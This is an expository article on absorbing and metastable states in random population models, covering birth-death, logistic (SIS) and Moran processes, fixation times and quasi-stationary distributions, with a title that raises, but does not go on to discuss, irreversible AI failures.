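# Absorbing states and long-lived metastable states in random population models, and which of the two an "irreversible" AI failure is

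## Random population models: states, rates and finite size

A random population model describes how the number of individuals in a population, or the number of each type, changes through births, deaths and other events that happen at random times. Ecologists use these models to estimate extinction risk, epidemiologists use them to follow an infection through a group of hosts, and evolutionary game theorists use them to study how strategies spread by reproduction or imitation.

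In many of these models, a population can enter an absorbing state, which it can never leave. It can also settle into a metastable state, which it will eventually leave, but only after a very long time. Someone who calls the loss of a species or the failure of an AI system irreversible may have either kind of state in mind.

### States, rates and the master equation

The usual framework is the continuous-time Markov chain, which consists of a list of states, such as the number of individuals alive (0, 1, 2 and so on), and a transition rate for each possible jump from one state to another. If the rate from state i to state j is q, a process in state i jumps to j within the next short interval Δt with a probability close to q·Δt. The rates depend only on the present state, so a population of 40 that has just fallen from 90 has the same prospects as a population of 40 that has just grown from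 10. Where age or past exposure matters, the modeller has to include it in the state.

The waiting time in each state follows an exponential distribution whose mean is one divided by the sum of the exit rates. The chain then jumps to each possible destination with probability proportional to that destination's rate. The Gillespie algorithm simulates the chain exactly by repeating these two random draws. Epidemiologists use it widely to test scenarios, according to the *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics*. If all of a state's exit rates are zero, the chain never leaves that state.

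A birth-death process is a chain that moves only one step at a time. From n individuals it goes to n + 1 at the birth rate λ_n and to n − 1 at the death rate μ_n. Let p_n(t) be the probability that the population has n individuals at time t. State n gains probability when a population of n − 1 has a birth or a population of n + 1 has a death, and it loses probability when a population of n has either. Adding these flows gives the master equation:

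dp_n/dt = λ_{n−1}·p_{n−1} + μ_{n+1}·p_{n+1} − (λ_n + μ_n)·p_n

There is one such equation for each n, and together they are exact. If an empty population has no births, so that λ_0 = 0, the equation for n = 0 becomes dp_0/dt = μ_1·p_1. The right-hand side is never negative, so the probability that the population is extinct can rise but never fall.

### The logistic model, also known as the SIS model

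The logistic model is about the simplest birth-death process in which a population limits its own growth. Its rates are

λ_n = R0·n(1 − n/N) and μ_n = n.

The system size N sets the scale of the population, and R0 is the mean number of new individuals that one individual produces when the population is sparse. Each individual dies at rate 1, so time is measured in mean lifetimes. The model can be pictured as N sites with room for one individual each. Every individual sends offspring to random sites at rate R0, and each offspring survives only if its site is empty, which has probability 1 − n/N when n sites are occupied. Crowding therefore lowers the birth rate but doesn't change the death rate. Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010), in *Stochastic models of population extinction*, also describe variants in which crowding raises the death rate or affects both rates, with births and deaths still balancing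 at a population of N(1 − 1/R0).

The same rates describe an infection among N hosts, n of whom have it. Epidemiologists call this the SIS model, for susceptible-infective-susceptible, because a host who recovers can immediately catch the infection again. In *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic*, Brightwell, House and Luczak (2013) assume that each infective host meets a random member of the population at rate λ, infects that member if susceptible, and recovers at rate μ. If time is measured in units of the mean infection duration, μ becomes 1 and λ becomes R0 = λ/μ. The three authors regard the model as too simple for most real epidemics, though it can suit sexually transmitted and hospital-acquired infections. Feller formulated the model in 1939, and Weiss and Dishon rediscovered it in 1971.

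With R0 = 2 and N = 100 the rates, in events per mean lifetime, come out as follows.

| Individuals n | Birth rate λ_n | Death rate μ_n | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 1 | +0.98 |
| 20 | 32 | 20 | +12 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 80 | 32 | 80 | −48 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

Births outpace deaths when n is between 0 and 50, and deaths outpace births above 50. The two rates are equal at n = 50, where about a hundred events happen per lifetime and cancel on average, and at n = 0, where no events happen. At n = 1, the next event is a death with probability 1/2.98, or about one in three, so a population with R0 well above 1 can still die out right after its start.

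### The Moran model

In the Moran model the total number of individuals stays at N and only the mix of two types, A and B, changes. The state is the number i of A individuals. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, break each step of the model into selection, reproduction and replacement. Chance picks one individual to reproduce, with a probability proportional to its fitness. That individual makes one identical copy, and the copy takes the place of a random member of the population. If f_A and f_B are the fitnesses of the two types, a step raises i by one with probability

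T⁺(i) = [i·f_A / (i·f_A + (N − i)·f_B)] · (N − i)/N

and lowers it by one with probability

T⁻(i) = [(N − i)·f_B / (i·f_A + (N − i)·f_B)] · i/N.

If these steps occur at random times, at rate N, each individual is replaced once per unit of time on average. The model is then a continuous-time birth-death process with λ_i = N·T⁺(i) and μ_i = N·T⁻(i).

Fitness can be constant for each type, or it can depend on the mix of types in the population. Traulsen and colleagues model the second case as a game in which an A individual earns a against another A and b against a B, while a B individual earns c against an A and d against another B. Fitness is then 1 − w + w·π, where π is an individual's average payoff and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection. At w = 0 the payoffs have no effect, so T⁺ equals T⁻ and i is as likely to rise as to fall.

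Traulsen and Hauert (2009) point out in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that such processes cover not only biological evolution but also cultural evolution, in which people imitate others who do better. In both cases, both rates are zero at i = 0 and i = N, because copying cannot bring back a type that no member of the population still has.

### Large populations and the deterministic equation

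For large N both models reduce to a single differential equation without any randomness. In the logistic model, let x = n/N be the occupied share of the sites, or the infected share of the hosts. The birth rate is then N·R0·x(1 − x) and the death rate is N·x, so both grow in proportion to N. Over a short interval Δt, births minus deaths have a mean of N·[R0·x(1 − x) − x]·Δt and a variance of N·[R0·x(1 − x) + x]·Δt. Dividing by N gives the change in the share x. The mean of that change does not depend on N, while its standard deviation shrinks as 1/√N. As N goes to infinity the random part disappears and the deterministic equation remains:

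dx/dt = R0·x(1 − x) − x

Demographic noise is the randomness in the fates of single individuals. It exists even when all individuals have identical birth and death rates, but it averages out in a large population, just as the share of heads tends to be closer to half in a thousand coin tosses than in ten. Environmental noise, such as a run of harsh winters, affects all individuals at once, so it does not average out.

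A fixed point is a value of x at which dx/dt = 0. It attracts if nearby values move towards it and repels if they move away. The logistic equation has the fixed points x = 0 and x* = 1 − 1/R0. The slope of the right-hand side is R0 − 1 − 2·R0·x, and a small displacement from a fixed point grows if the slope there is positive and shrinks if it is negative. The slope is R0 − 1 at zero and 1 − R0 at x*, so for R0 above 1 zero repels and x* attracts. For R0 below 1 zero attracts, and there is no positive fixed point. With R0 = 2 the attracting point is one half, and x approaches it quickly. From a start at 1 percent, the solution x(t) = 0.5/(1 + 49·e^(−t)) reaches 49.9 percent within ten mean lifetimes.

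The same limit in the Moran model, with x now the share of type A, gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)·(f_A − f_B)/f̄,

where f̄ is the mean fitness in the population. This is a version of the replicator equation, in which a type spreads if its fitness is above the average. The standard version lacks the division by f̄, which changes the speed of the motion and leaves the fixed points where they are. *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (2025) derives the standard version for weak selection. The ends x = 0 and x = 1 are always fixed points. What happens between them depends on the payoffs, and Traulsen and Hauert distinguish four cases:

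- **Dominance.** One type does better at every mix. The end where everyone is of that type attracts, and the other end repels.
- **Coordination.** Each type does better against A or against B if it is of the same type as its opponent (a > c and d > b). Both ends attract, and a repelling point x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d) lies between them.
- **Coexistence.** Each type does better when it is rare (c > a and b > d). Both ends repel, and x* attracts.
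- **Neutrality.** The types earn the same. Every x is a fixed point, and only demographic noise moves the population.

In simulations, the noise shrinks as the population size N grows. Traulsen and Hauert started with populations that were 20 percent a dominant type, A, let individuals imitate one another for up to 4N steps, and collected 100,000 runs. The runs soon spread widely around the deterministic path when N was 100, but stayed in a narrow band around it when N was 10,000.

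### The puzzle at R0 = 2

Under the deterministic equation with R0 = 2, a logistic population that starts above zero goes to N/2 and stays there. In the random model the same population dies out with probability 1, however large N is, because from any n there is some chance that the next n events are all deaths. That chance never drops below some minimum, so with unlimited time such a run of deaths eventually happens.

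Schreiber, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Extinction and quasi-stationarity for discrete-time, endemic SIS and SIR models*, call this a "puzzling difference" and also find it in discrete-time models. A similar difference occurs in the coexistence case of the Moran model, where the deterministic equation keeps both types at x* forever but the random process ends with only A or only B. It does not occur in the logistic model when R0 is below 1, because the population goes to zero in both the deterministic and random versions.

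Zero repels in the deterministic equation when R0 is above 1, but this only means that small positive populations tend to grow. In the random model, a population of exactly zero stays at zero because no one is left to reproduce. Assaf and Meerson (2009), in *Extinction of metastable stochastic populations*, treat populations for which zero repels and others for which it attracts, as it can when individuals at low density fail to find mates. Extinction is final in both cases because every rate vanishes at n = 0. This assumes there is no immigration, a condition that Méléard and Villemonais (2011) state explicitly in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*.

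The rest of the puzzle comes from the order of two limits. The population follows the deterministic equation if N grows while the time is fixed, but it dies out if time runs on while N is fixed. Kurtz proved in 1971, as Brightwell and colleagues recount, that the random share n/N stays close to the deterministic solution over any fixed stretch of time once N is large enough. *An elementary proof of convergence to the mean-field equations for an epidemic* (2015) proves a similar result for the SIS model with simpler tools, showing that the mean squared gap between the random and the deterministic infected share goes to zero uniformly over a finite interval as N grows. Neither theorem covers the extinction, because for R0 above 1 the time to extinction grows exponentially with N and eventually exceeds any fixed interval.

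That time is very long even for small populations. For R0 = 2 and N = 100, a large-N formula that Ovaskainen and Meerson quote gives a mean of about 120 million lifetimes. For an infection that lasts a week in each host, that is more than two million years. In the meantime, the number of infected hosts fluctuates around 50 with a standard deviation of about 7. Ovaskainen and Meerson used the same R0 and N to simulate a variant in which crowding affects both births and deaths, and they remark that such runs can give the impression that the population will persist indefinitely.

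Suppose an observer watches two such populations for a thousand lifetimes. One is empty and stays empty. The other fluctuates around 50 and has only about a 1 in 120,000 chance of dying out during that time. The observer sees both conditions last, although the empty population can never leave its state and the other is certain to die out eventually.

An absorbing state, which a system can never leave, can look the same from outside as a metastable state, which it could leave but in practice doesn't. The question is how to tell them apart, and which of the two an "irreversible" AI failure is.

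## Absorbing states: extinction and fixation

A state is absorbing if every rate out of it is exactly zero in the model. If the total exit rate is 10⁻¹² per lifetime, the mean stay is a trillion lifetimes, but the process can still leave, so the state is not absorbing. In models that move in discrete steps, the probability of leaving must be exactly zero. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process with three or more strategies* (2018) calls the states 0 and N absorbing because the probability of a transition from either of them to any other state is zero.

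An absorbing set is a group of states that the process cannot leave once it enters, although it may keep moving among them. Mathematicians call such a set closed, and the University of Washington's *491 MC review* treats an absorbing state as a closed set with a single member. A Moran model with three types, A, B and C, also has larger absorbing sets. Once C is lost, it never comes back, but the proportions of A and B can still change. The states without C therefore form an absorbing set, which includes the two absorbing states "all A" and "all B".

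The zero probabilities of leaving these states come from the modeller's assumptions. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) attributes the absorbing states at the two ends of such models to the absence of mutations. With even rare mutation, the population could leave either state.

### Why a finite chain always ends in an absorbing state

If a chain has finitely many states and can reach an absorbing state from each of them, it eventually reaches one with probability 1. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* gives a short proof.

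For each non-absorbing state i, let m_i be the smallest number of jumps that can lead to an absorbing state, and let p_i be the probability that the chain, starting from i, has not reached one after m_i jumps. At least one path of m_i jumps reaches an absorbing state, so p_i is below 1. Let m be the largest of the m_i and p the largest of the p_i. From any state, the probability of not being absorbed within m jumps is at most p. The probability of not being absorbed within k·m jumps is therefore at most p^k, which goes to zero as k grows. In continuous time, the proof applies to the sequence of jumps, and each wait between jumps is finite.

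The logistic population with R0 = 2 and N = 100 meets both conditions, since it has 101 states and a run of deaths can always empty it. Starting from a full population, the probability that the next hundred events are all deaths is about 1 in 10²⁸. The proof guarantees eventual extinction, but only bounds the mean time to it at roughly 10³⁰ events. The actual mean is far smaller, around 10¹⁰ events, because the population usually drifts down to zero with many births on the way.

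LibreTexts, like most textbooks, calls every non-absorbing state of such a chain transient. The term can mislead because it suggests something brief in everyday language, while this population spends millions of lifetimes in the transient states around n = 50.

### Populations without a ceiling

The proof needs a finite number of states, and absorption can fail when there are infinitely many. In a branching process, each individual reproduces and dies independently of all the others. Suppose each one produces offspring at rate R0 and dies at rate 1, as in the logistic model but without crowding. Extinction is still absorbing and still reachable from every population size.

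Let q be the probability that the descendants of a single founder eventually die out. The first event is the founder's death with probability 1/(1 + R0). Otherwise it is a birth, after which there are two individuals whose lines both have to die out, independently of each other. Therefore

q = 1/(1 + R0) + [R0/(1 + R0)]·q².

This equation has the solutions q = 1 and q = 1/R0. The probability of extinction by time t starts at zero and rises towards the smaller solution. If R0 is at most 1, the smaller solution is q = 1, so extinction is certain. If R0 is above 1, it is q = 1/R0, so the line survives for ever with probability 1 − 1/R0. With R0 = 2, a single founder's line has an even chance of surviving, and the probability that ten founders' lines all die out is 1 in 1,024.

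The proof fails at the step that picks the largest p_i. A surviving population keeps growing, which lowers its risk of extinction. Each p_i is below 1, but they approach 1 as the population grows, so no number below 1 is an upper bound for all of them.

No real population can grow without limit, so "survives for ever" applies only to the model. The branching process still describes the early growth of a population with a ceiling well. In the logistic model with R0 = 2 and N = 100, about half of single founders leave a line that disappears within a few lifetimes. The other lines grow to around 50 individuals and last a very long time before going extinct.

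### The fundamental matrix

For a finite chain, one matrix contains both the odds of each ending and the mean time until it. Let Q be the table of one-step probabilities between the non-absorbing states only. The entry of Q^k in row i and column j is the probability that a chain that started in i is in j after k steps. Adding these up over all k gives the expected number of steps spent in j:

F = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹,

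where I is the identity matrix. F is the fundamental matrix. The sum of row i is the mean number of steps to absorption from i. If R holds the one-step probabilities from non-absorbing to absorbing states, the product F·R gives the probability of ending in each of the latter.

The example in LibreTexts is a drunkard on a street with corners 0 to 4. He steps left or right with equal probability until he reaches his home at corner 0 or a bar at corner 4, and he stays at whichever he reaches first. If he starts at corner 1, he spends an average of 1.5 steps there, one at corner 2 and half a step at corner 3, for an average total of three steps. He ends up at home with probability 3/4.

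The neutral Moran model with four individuals is the same walk with pauses, which occur when the newcomer replaces an individual of its own type. The number of A individuals changes with probability 3/8 per step when there are one or three of them, and with probability 1/2 when there are two, so a visit lasts on average 8/3 steps in the first case and 2 in the second. The pauses don't affect which end the walk reaches, so a single A individual takes over with probability 1/4, the same as the drunkard's probability of reaching the bar. Multiplying the mean number of visits to each state by their mean length gives a mean time until one type is gone of 1.5·(8/3) + 1·2 + 0.5·(8/3), or about 7.3 steps instead of 3.

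### Fixation probabilities and times in birth-death processes

Birth-death processes move one individual at a time, so explicit formulas can replace the matrix. Let φ_i be the probability that type A takes over a population in which i individuals are A. Then φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. In between, φ_i has to equal its own average value after the next step. Writing γ_i = μ_i/λ_i for the ratio of the death rate to the birth rate, Traulsen and Hauert reduce this condition to

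φ_{i+1} − φ_i = γ_i·(φ_i − φ_{i−1}).

Each increment is the previous one times γ, and all N increments add up to 1. This gives

φ_i = (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{i−1} γ_1·γ_2⋯γ_k) / (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} γ_1·γ_2⋯γ_k).

The fixation probability depends only on the ratios of the rates, not on how fast events happen. In the Moran model γ_i is f_B/f_A. If the types are equally fit, every γ_i is 1 and φ_i = i/N. If A is always r times as fit as B, a single A individual takes over with probability (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N). With r = 1.1 and N = 100 that is 9 percent, so a mutant with a 10 percent advantage is lost by chance about 91 percent of the time, usually while it is still rare. For large N the fixation probability approaches 1 − 1/r, which is the survival probability of a branching process with R0 = r.

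The mean time depends on which runs one counts. The unconditional fixation time covers all of them and ends when either type has gone. The conditional fixation time covers only the runs in which a given type wins. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, give the unconditional time for a single A individual as

t_1 = φ_1 · Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} Σ_{l=1}^{k} [1/T⁺(l)]·γ_{l+1}⋯γ_k,

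where T⁺(l) is the probability that a step raises the number of A individuals from l to l + 1. For the conditional time, φ_l goes inside the inner sum and replaces the φ_1 in front. In the neutral Moran model the two come out as N·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)) and N(N − 1) steps. Dividing by N converts steps into generations.

With N = 100, the unconditional mean time is about 518 steps and the conditional mean time is 9,900. They differ so much because 99 of 100 mutants die out, after 423 steps on average, and the one that reaches fixation takes more than twenty times as long. Hardly any run lasts close to 518 steps. In *When the mean is not enough*, Ashcroft, Traulsen and Galla (2015) warn that the mean may be inadequate when the distribution of times is broad and skewed, and they calculate the whole distribution for birth-death processes with two absorbing states.

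The logistic model has only one absorbing state, and its mean extinction time follows from a shorter recursion. Let D_n be the mean time the population takes to fall from n to n − 1 for the first time. Then

D_n = 1/μ_n + (λ_n/μ_n)·D_{n+1},

starting from D_N = 1/μ_N at the top. The mean extinction time from n is D_1 + D_2 + … + D_n. For R0 = 2 and N = 100 this gives about 63 million lifetimes from a single founder and about 128 million from the level around 50, close to the 120 million of the large-N formula. The mean for the single founder is about half as long because half of the founders' lines die out almost at once. Again the average falls between two very different outcomes.

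### Antal and Scheuring's fixation times

In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring (2006) studied how long fixation takes when fitness depends on the mix of types. They used a Moran process in which an individual's fitness comes entirely from its payoffs in a two-strategy game, and calculated the conditional fixation time, which is how long a single mutant takes to take over, given that it does.

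Antal and Scheuring use the neutral game as their baseline. A single mutant fixes with probability 1/N, and when it does, fixation takes N(N − 1) steps on average. For large N that is three times as long as for a simple random walk that moves at every step, because the Moran process often stays in the same state. They call fixation fast if it takes fewer than N(N − 1) steps and slow if it takes more.

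They also found that the average fixation time is the same for both strategies in any given game. If A dominates B, a single B individual almost never takes over, but when it does, it takes as long on average as a single A individual. Their proof pairs every successful path of an A mutant with the same path run backwards, which is a successful path of equal length for a B mutant. The probabilities of the two paths differ by a factor that is the same for all pairs, so it cancels when the average is calculated.

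For large populations they obtained the following behaviour, where b and d are again the payoffs of A and B against a B.

| Game | Chance that a single A fixes | Steps to fixation, if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A dominates | 1 − d/b | about N ln N |
| B dominates | exponentially small | about N ln N |
| Coordination | exponentially small | about N ln N |
| Neutral | 1/N | about N² |
| Coexistence | constant or exponentially small, depending on the payoffs | exponentially large |

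The entries for time leave out constant factors, and the entry on chance for coexistence applies only if the game favours one strategy at least slightly. Fixation is fast whenever at least one pure strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare mutants cannot invade a large population that plays it, as in the dominance and coordination games. The term N ln N comes from the beginning and end of a takeover, when one type is rare and most steps change nothing. In a coexistence game, neither pure strategy is stable. Selection pushes the population back to the mixture whenever one type gets ahead, so fixation requires a long run of chance changes in the opposite direction.

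In the coordination case, "fast" describes only how long a successful takeover lasts once the successful mutant has appeared. With payoffs of 2 for meeting one's own type and 1 for meeting the other, and N = 100, a single mutant succeeds about twice in a billion attempts. A population of B players would typically last a very long time before A players took over, even though the takeover itself would be quick.

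Antal and Scheuring show that near the border between coexistence and dominance, the exponential growth appears only in larger populations. In small ones, fixation in a coexistence game can even be faster than in the neutral game. The large-N results also rely on replacing sums with integrals, which Souza, Ferreira and Neves (2018), in *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies*, describe as a non-rigorous approximation. They derive the fixation probabilities more rigorously and find that the earlier ones are correct qualitatively and sometimes quantitatively, but they don't analyze fixation times. Antal and Scheuring evaluated their exact formula for the times numerically for large N and found the predicted growth.

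### A coexistence game in numbers

Let each individual earn 1 when it meets its own type and 2 when it meets the other, so that a = d = 1 and b = c = 2. Whichever type is rarer does better, and the deterministic equation settles at an even mixture. For this game Antal and Scheuring's large-N formula gives a fixation time that grows as √N·(32/27)^N, or roughly as e^(0.17N). Their exact formulas give these values for a single mutant:

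| | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral game: chance of fixation | 5% | 1% |
| Neutral game: mean steps to fixation | 380 | 9,900 |
| Coexistence game: chance of fixation | 21% | 24% |
| Coexistence game: mean steps to fixation | about 1,220 | about 1.7 billion |

As N rises from 20 to 100, the time to absorption rises from 19 to 99 generations in the neutral game and from 61 to 17 million in the coexistence game. The coexistence game therefore takes about three times as long as the neutral one at N = 20 and about 170,000 times as long at N = 100. For a hundred bacteria that divide once an hour, 17 million generations is about 1,900 years.

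The chance of fixation, by contrast, hardly changes with N and is far higher than in the neutral game. A single mutant earns nearly twice as much as the residents, so in a large population its line escapes early extinction about half the time. The population then settles near the even mixture. It stays there so long that which type came first no longer affects the outcome, and each type fixes with probability one half. The mutant's overall chance of fixation is therefore about one quarter, but fixation would take longer than a human lifetime.

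### What the word "absorbing" leaves open

The neutral game and the coexistence game have the same absorbing states, all A and all B. In both games the population is certain to reach one of these states and can never leave it. But with N = 100, a winning mutant needs 99 generations to take over in the neutral game and 17 million in the coexistence game. Extinction in the logistic model is similar. The line of a single founder lasts about 1.4 lifetimes on average if R0 is 0.5 and 63 million if R0 is 2, but extinction is permanent in both cases. The time to reach an absorbing state depends on all the other states, so it can't be inferred from the fact that the population can never leave.

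The absorption time can also depend on who competes with whom. *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process* (2025) places the individuals on a network in which offspring can only replace neighbours. Some steps begin with a birth and others with a death, and the order can change both the fixation probability and the absorption time on the same network. If the mutant has a constant fitness advantage, the mean absorption time on suitable random networks of n individuals is at most of order n⁴, with high probability over the choice of network. This bound grows much more slowly than the exponential time of the coexistence game.

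An absorbing state also need not be bad. In the SIS model, the absorbing state is the one with no infections, so the end of an epidemic is absorbing, just as the extinction of a species is. The lasting infection around n = 50, which a health authority fears, is not absorbing, because the model is certain to leave it eventually.

The same chain can have both a welcome and an unwelcome absorbing state. Antal and Scheuring discuss a repeated game between players who always defect and players of tit-for-tat, who cooperate at first and then copy their opponent's last move. Without mutation, a population made up entirely of either type stays that way, so lasting cooperation and lasting defection are both absorbing states. They report that, at suitable population sizes, a single tit-for-tat player among defectors can be four or five times as likely to take over as a neutral mutant, while a single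 defector among tit-for-tat players is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant.

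## Quasi-stationary distributions: the population before absorption

A stationary distribution assigns each state a probability that stays the same as the process runs. It is the usual description of a random process that has settled down, but it can't describe how a population that is certain to die out behaves before extinction. In the logistic model, the only stationary distribution puts probability 1 on n = 0, whether R0 is 0.5 or 2, so it leaves out the millions of lifetimes that the population with R0 = 2 spends around n = 50.

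In practice, people measure a different distribution. Dickman and Vidigal, in *Quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic processes with an absorbing state*, remark that physicists who simulate the "stationary" properties of such models study the populations that have not died out yet. Suppose someone runs a million copies of the population, discards each copy when it dies out, and plots the sizes of the rest. The number of surviving copies keeps falling, but the proportion of them at each size can settle to a constant value. These proportions form a quasi-stationary distribution.

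### From Yaglom to Darroch and Seneta

The idea of a quasi-stationary distribution comes from the Galton-Watson process, a generation-by-generation branching process that Galton and Watson devised to study the extinction of aristocratic surnames. Yaglom proved in 1947 that if individuals have fewer than one child on average, so that every line eventually dies out, the sizes of the lines still alive approach a fixed distribution. Bartlett applied the term "quasi-stationarity" to biological populations in 1957 and later coined "quasi-stationary distribution". Darroch and Seneta worked out the theory for finite chains, in discrete time in 1965 and in continuous time in 1967.

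Let T be the time of extinction and n(t) the population size at time t. Méléard and Villemonais distinguish two definitions:

- **Yaglom limit.** The probabilities P(n(t) = j | T > t) approach fixed values α_j as t grows, and these values are the same for every starting size.
- **Quasi-stationary distribution.** If the starting size has distribution α, then P(n(t) = j | T > t) = α_j at every later time t.

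Every Yaglom limit is a quasi-stationary distribution. The converse can fail, because a process has at most one Yaglom limit but some processes have many quasi-stationary distributions.

In the two-type Moran model, "survival" means that both types are still present, so the distribution covers states 1 to N − 1.

### Why absorption is exponential

Let g(t) be the probability that a population with starting distribution α is still alive at time t. To be alive at t + s, it has to survive until t and then for another s. If it has survived until t, its size again has distribution α, so its chance of surviving another s is g(s), just as it was at the start. Therefore

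g(t + s) = g(t)·g(s).

The only functions that satisfy this equation and fall from 1 to 0 have the form g(t) = e^(−θt) for some positive θ. The extinction time is therefore exactly exponential with mean 1/θ. If a population started from α has survived for a million lifetimes, its remaining time to extinction has the same distribution as that of a population just started from α.

Méléard and Villemonais connect this to human mortality. Greenwood and Irwin observed in 1932 that the death rate sometimes levels off among the very old, whereas demographers had long assumed that it rises exponentially with age. If a person's vitality is a random process that ends at zero, the survivors' vitality can approach a quasi-stationary distribution, and their death rate then approaches the constant θ.

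The value of θ comes from the transition rates. Let L be the table of rates between the non-absorbed states, with minus the total exit rate of each state on the diagonal. These exit rates include the rate of extinction. If p(t) is the row of probabilities of the non-absorbed states, the master equation for them is dp/dt = p·L. A population that starts from α has p(t) = e^(−θt)·α, and inserting this gives

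α·L = −θ·α.

So α is a left eigenvector of L with eigenvalue −θ. If each non-absorbed state can reach every other one, the Perron-Frobenius theorem implies that L has only one eigenvector with all entries positive, up to scaling, and its eigenvalue is the one closest to zero, called the leading eigenvalue. In a discrete-time model, as Schreiber and colleagues explain, the corresponding eigenvalue is the probability of surviving the next step. If that probability is 0.99, the mean time to extinction is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 steps.

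In a birth-death process, a population can die out only when it has one individual left, so adding up the components of the equation gives θ = μ_1·α_1. In the logistic model with R0 = 2 and N = 100, the mean time to extinction is about 128 million lifetimes, so a surviving population has only about a 1 in 128 million chance of being down to its last individual at any given moment.

### The case N = 2

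The SIS model with two hosts and R0 = 2 is small enough to solve by hand. With one infected host, the infection spreads to the other at rate λ_1 = 2·1·(1 − 1/2) = 1, and the host recovers at rate μ_1 = 1. With two infected hosts, no new infection is possible, and one of them recovers at rate μ_2 = 2. The restricted matrix is

| | to 1 | to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| from 1 | −2 | 1 |
| from 2 | 2 | −2 |

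The first row adds up to −1 instead of zero because probability passes from n = 1 into extinction at rate 1.

An eigenvalue −θ must satisfy (2 − θ)² = 2, so θ is 2 − √2 or 2 + √2. The smaller value, about 0.586, is the absorption rate. The first component of α·L = −θ·α is −2α_1 + 2α_2 = −θ·α_1, which gives α_2 = α_1/√2. Since the two probabilities sum to 1, the quasi-stationary distribution is (0.586, 0.414). The first entry equals θ, as it should with μ_1 = 1, and the mean time to extinction is 1/0.586, or 1.71 infection durations.

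The recursion from the previous section gives mean extinction times of 1.5 from one infected host and 2 from two, and their weighted average, 0.586·1.5 + 0.414·2, is again 1.71.

The master equation can also be solved exactly here, which shows how the surviving infections approach the distribution from either start.

| Time | Start with 1: still infected | Of these, with one infected host | Start with 2: still infected | Of these, with one infected host |
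|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 48% | 61.4% | 67% | 55.7% |
| 2 | 26% | 58.7% | 37% | 58.4% |
| limit | 0% | 58.6% | 0% | 58.6% |

After two infection durations, the number of hosts infected at the start has little effect on the composition of the surviving infections, but it still affects how many survive. An infection that began with two hosts remains about 1.41 times as likely to be present as one that began with a single host, no matter how much time passes.

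### The second eigenvalue and the speed of settling

In the table, the distance from the limit shrinks by a factor of about 17 between times 1 and 2. This factor is e^2.83, where 2.83 is the difference between the equation's two solutions for θ, 3.414 and 0.586.

The same holds for any finite chain whose non-absorbed states can all reach one another. Let −χ be the second eigenvalue. The probability of being in state j at time t after a start in i is

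π_i·α_j·e^(−θt) + terms that shrink like e^(−χt) or faster,

where π_i measures how much the starting state helps survival. Dividing by the probability of survival cancels both π_i and e^(−θt) from the leading term and leaves α_j. The error shrinks like e^(−(χ−θ)t), so the speed at which survivors settle is the gap χ − θ between the two eigenvalues.

Méléard and Villemonais computed both quantities for a population capped at 100, in which individuals die at rate 1 and reproduce at a fixed rate. With a birth rate of 1.1, they found θ = 5.84·10⁻⁵ and a gap of 0.103. Surviving populations therefore settle into the quasi-stationary distribution over about ten lifetimes, while extinction takes about 17,000. With a birth rate of 0.9, θ was 0.100 and the gap 0.102, so the population dies out about as fast as it settles. It still has a quasi-stationary distribution, so having one is not enough to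 make a state metastable.

The starting size also affected how many populations died out before the survivors came close to the quasi-stationary distribution. With a birth rate of 1.1, almost none of the populations that started at 100 had died out by then, but only 61 percent of those with ten founders and 9 percent of those with a single founder were still alive. These figures match the probability in the branching process that the founders' descendants persist, which is 1 − (1/1.1)¹⁰ = 0.61 for ten founders and 1 − 1/1.1 = 0.09 for one, so most of the losses are populations that never became established.

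Chazottes, Collet and Méléard (2014), in *Sharp asymptotics for the quasi-stationary distribution of birth-and-death processes*, proved a general result of this kind for a class of models with large populations. For a very long time, a population with n founders is either extinct, with probability about (μ_1/λ_1)^n, or distributed almost exactly as α.

Méléard and Villemonais show that a process conditioned never to die out has the stationary distribution α_i·π_i, with the π_i scaled so that these products add up to 1. In the two-host example, this distribution is (0.5, 0.5), whereas conditioning only on survival so far gives (0.586, 0.414). An infection that will never die out is therefore less likely to be down to a single host than one that has survived until now.

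### None, one or infinitely many

Darroch and Seneta proved that a finite chain has exactly one quasi-stationary distribution, and that this distribution is the Yaglom limit, if every non-absorbed state can reach every other. The logistic model meets this condition for any N.

The condition can fail when there are several types, because a lost type doesn't return. Méléard and Villemonais simulated three competing types with different growth rates and conditioned on at least one type being alive. The types disappeared one after the other, and the probability that only the fastest-growing type was left approached 1. Conditioning on all three being present gives a different quasi-stationary distribution, in which they coexist, at least when the strengths of competition satisfy a symmetry condition. The modeller therefore has to define survival before looking for a quasi-stationary distribution.

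With infinitely many states there may be no quasi-stationary distribution, exactly one, or infinitely many, as Seneta and Vere-Jones showed in 1966. The branching process with birth rate R0 and death rate 1 has none for R0 = 1. The surviving populations keep growing larger, so their sizes never settle. For R0 below 1, Méléard and Villemonais derive the Yaglom limit

α_k = (1 − R0)·R0^(k−1), with θ = 1 − R0.

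With R0 = 0.5, half of the surviving populations have one individual, a quarter have two, and so on. There is also a quasi-stationary distribution for every θ between 0 and 1 − R0. These other distributions contain more very large populations, which take longer to die out and, as they shrink, replenish the smaller sizes. The explicit formula gives a quasi-stationary distribution for R0 below 1, contrary to Dickman and Vidigal's statement that the linear birth-death process has none.

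Van Doorn found a test for how many quasi-stationary distributions a birth-death process has when it is certain to die out. Let D_n again be the mean time to fall from n to n − 1. There is exactly one quasi-stationary distribution if the infinite sum D_2 + D_3 + … is finite, and either none or infinitely many if the sum is infinite. A finite sum means that the mean time to fall to a moderate size stays below a fixed limit, however large the starting population. The sum is finite for a logistic model without a population ceiling if crowding raises the death rate.

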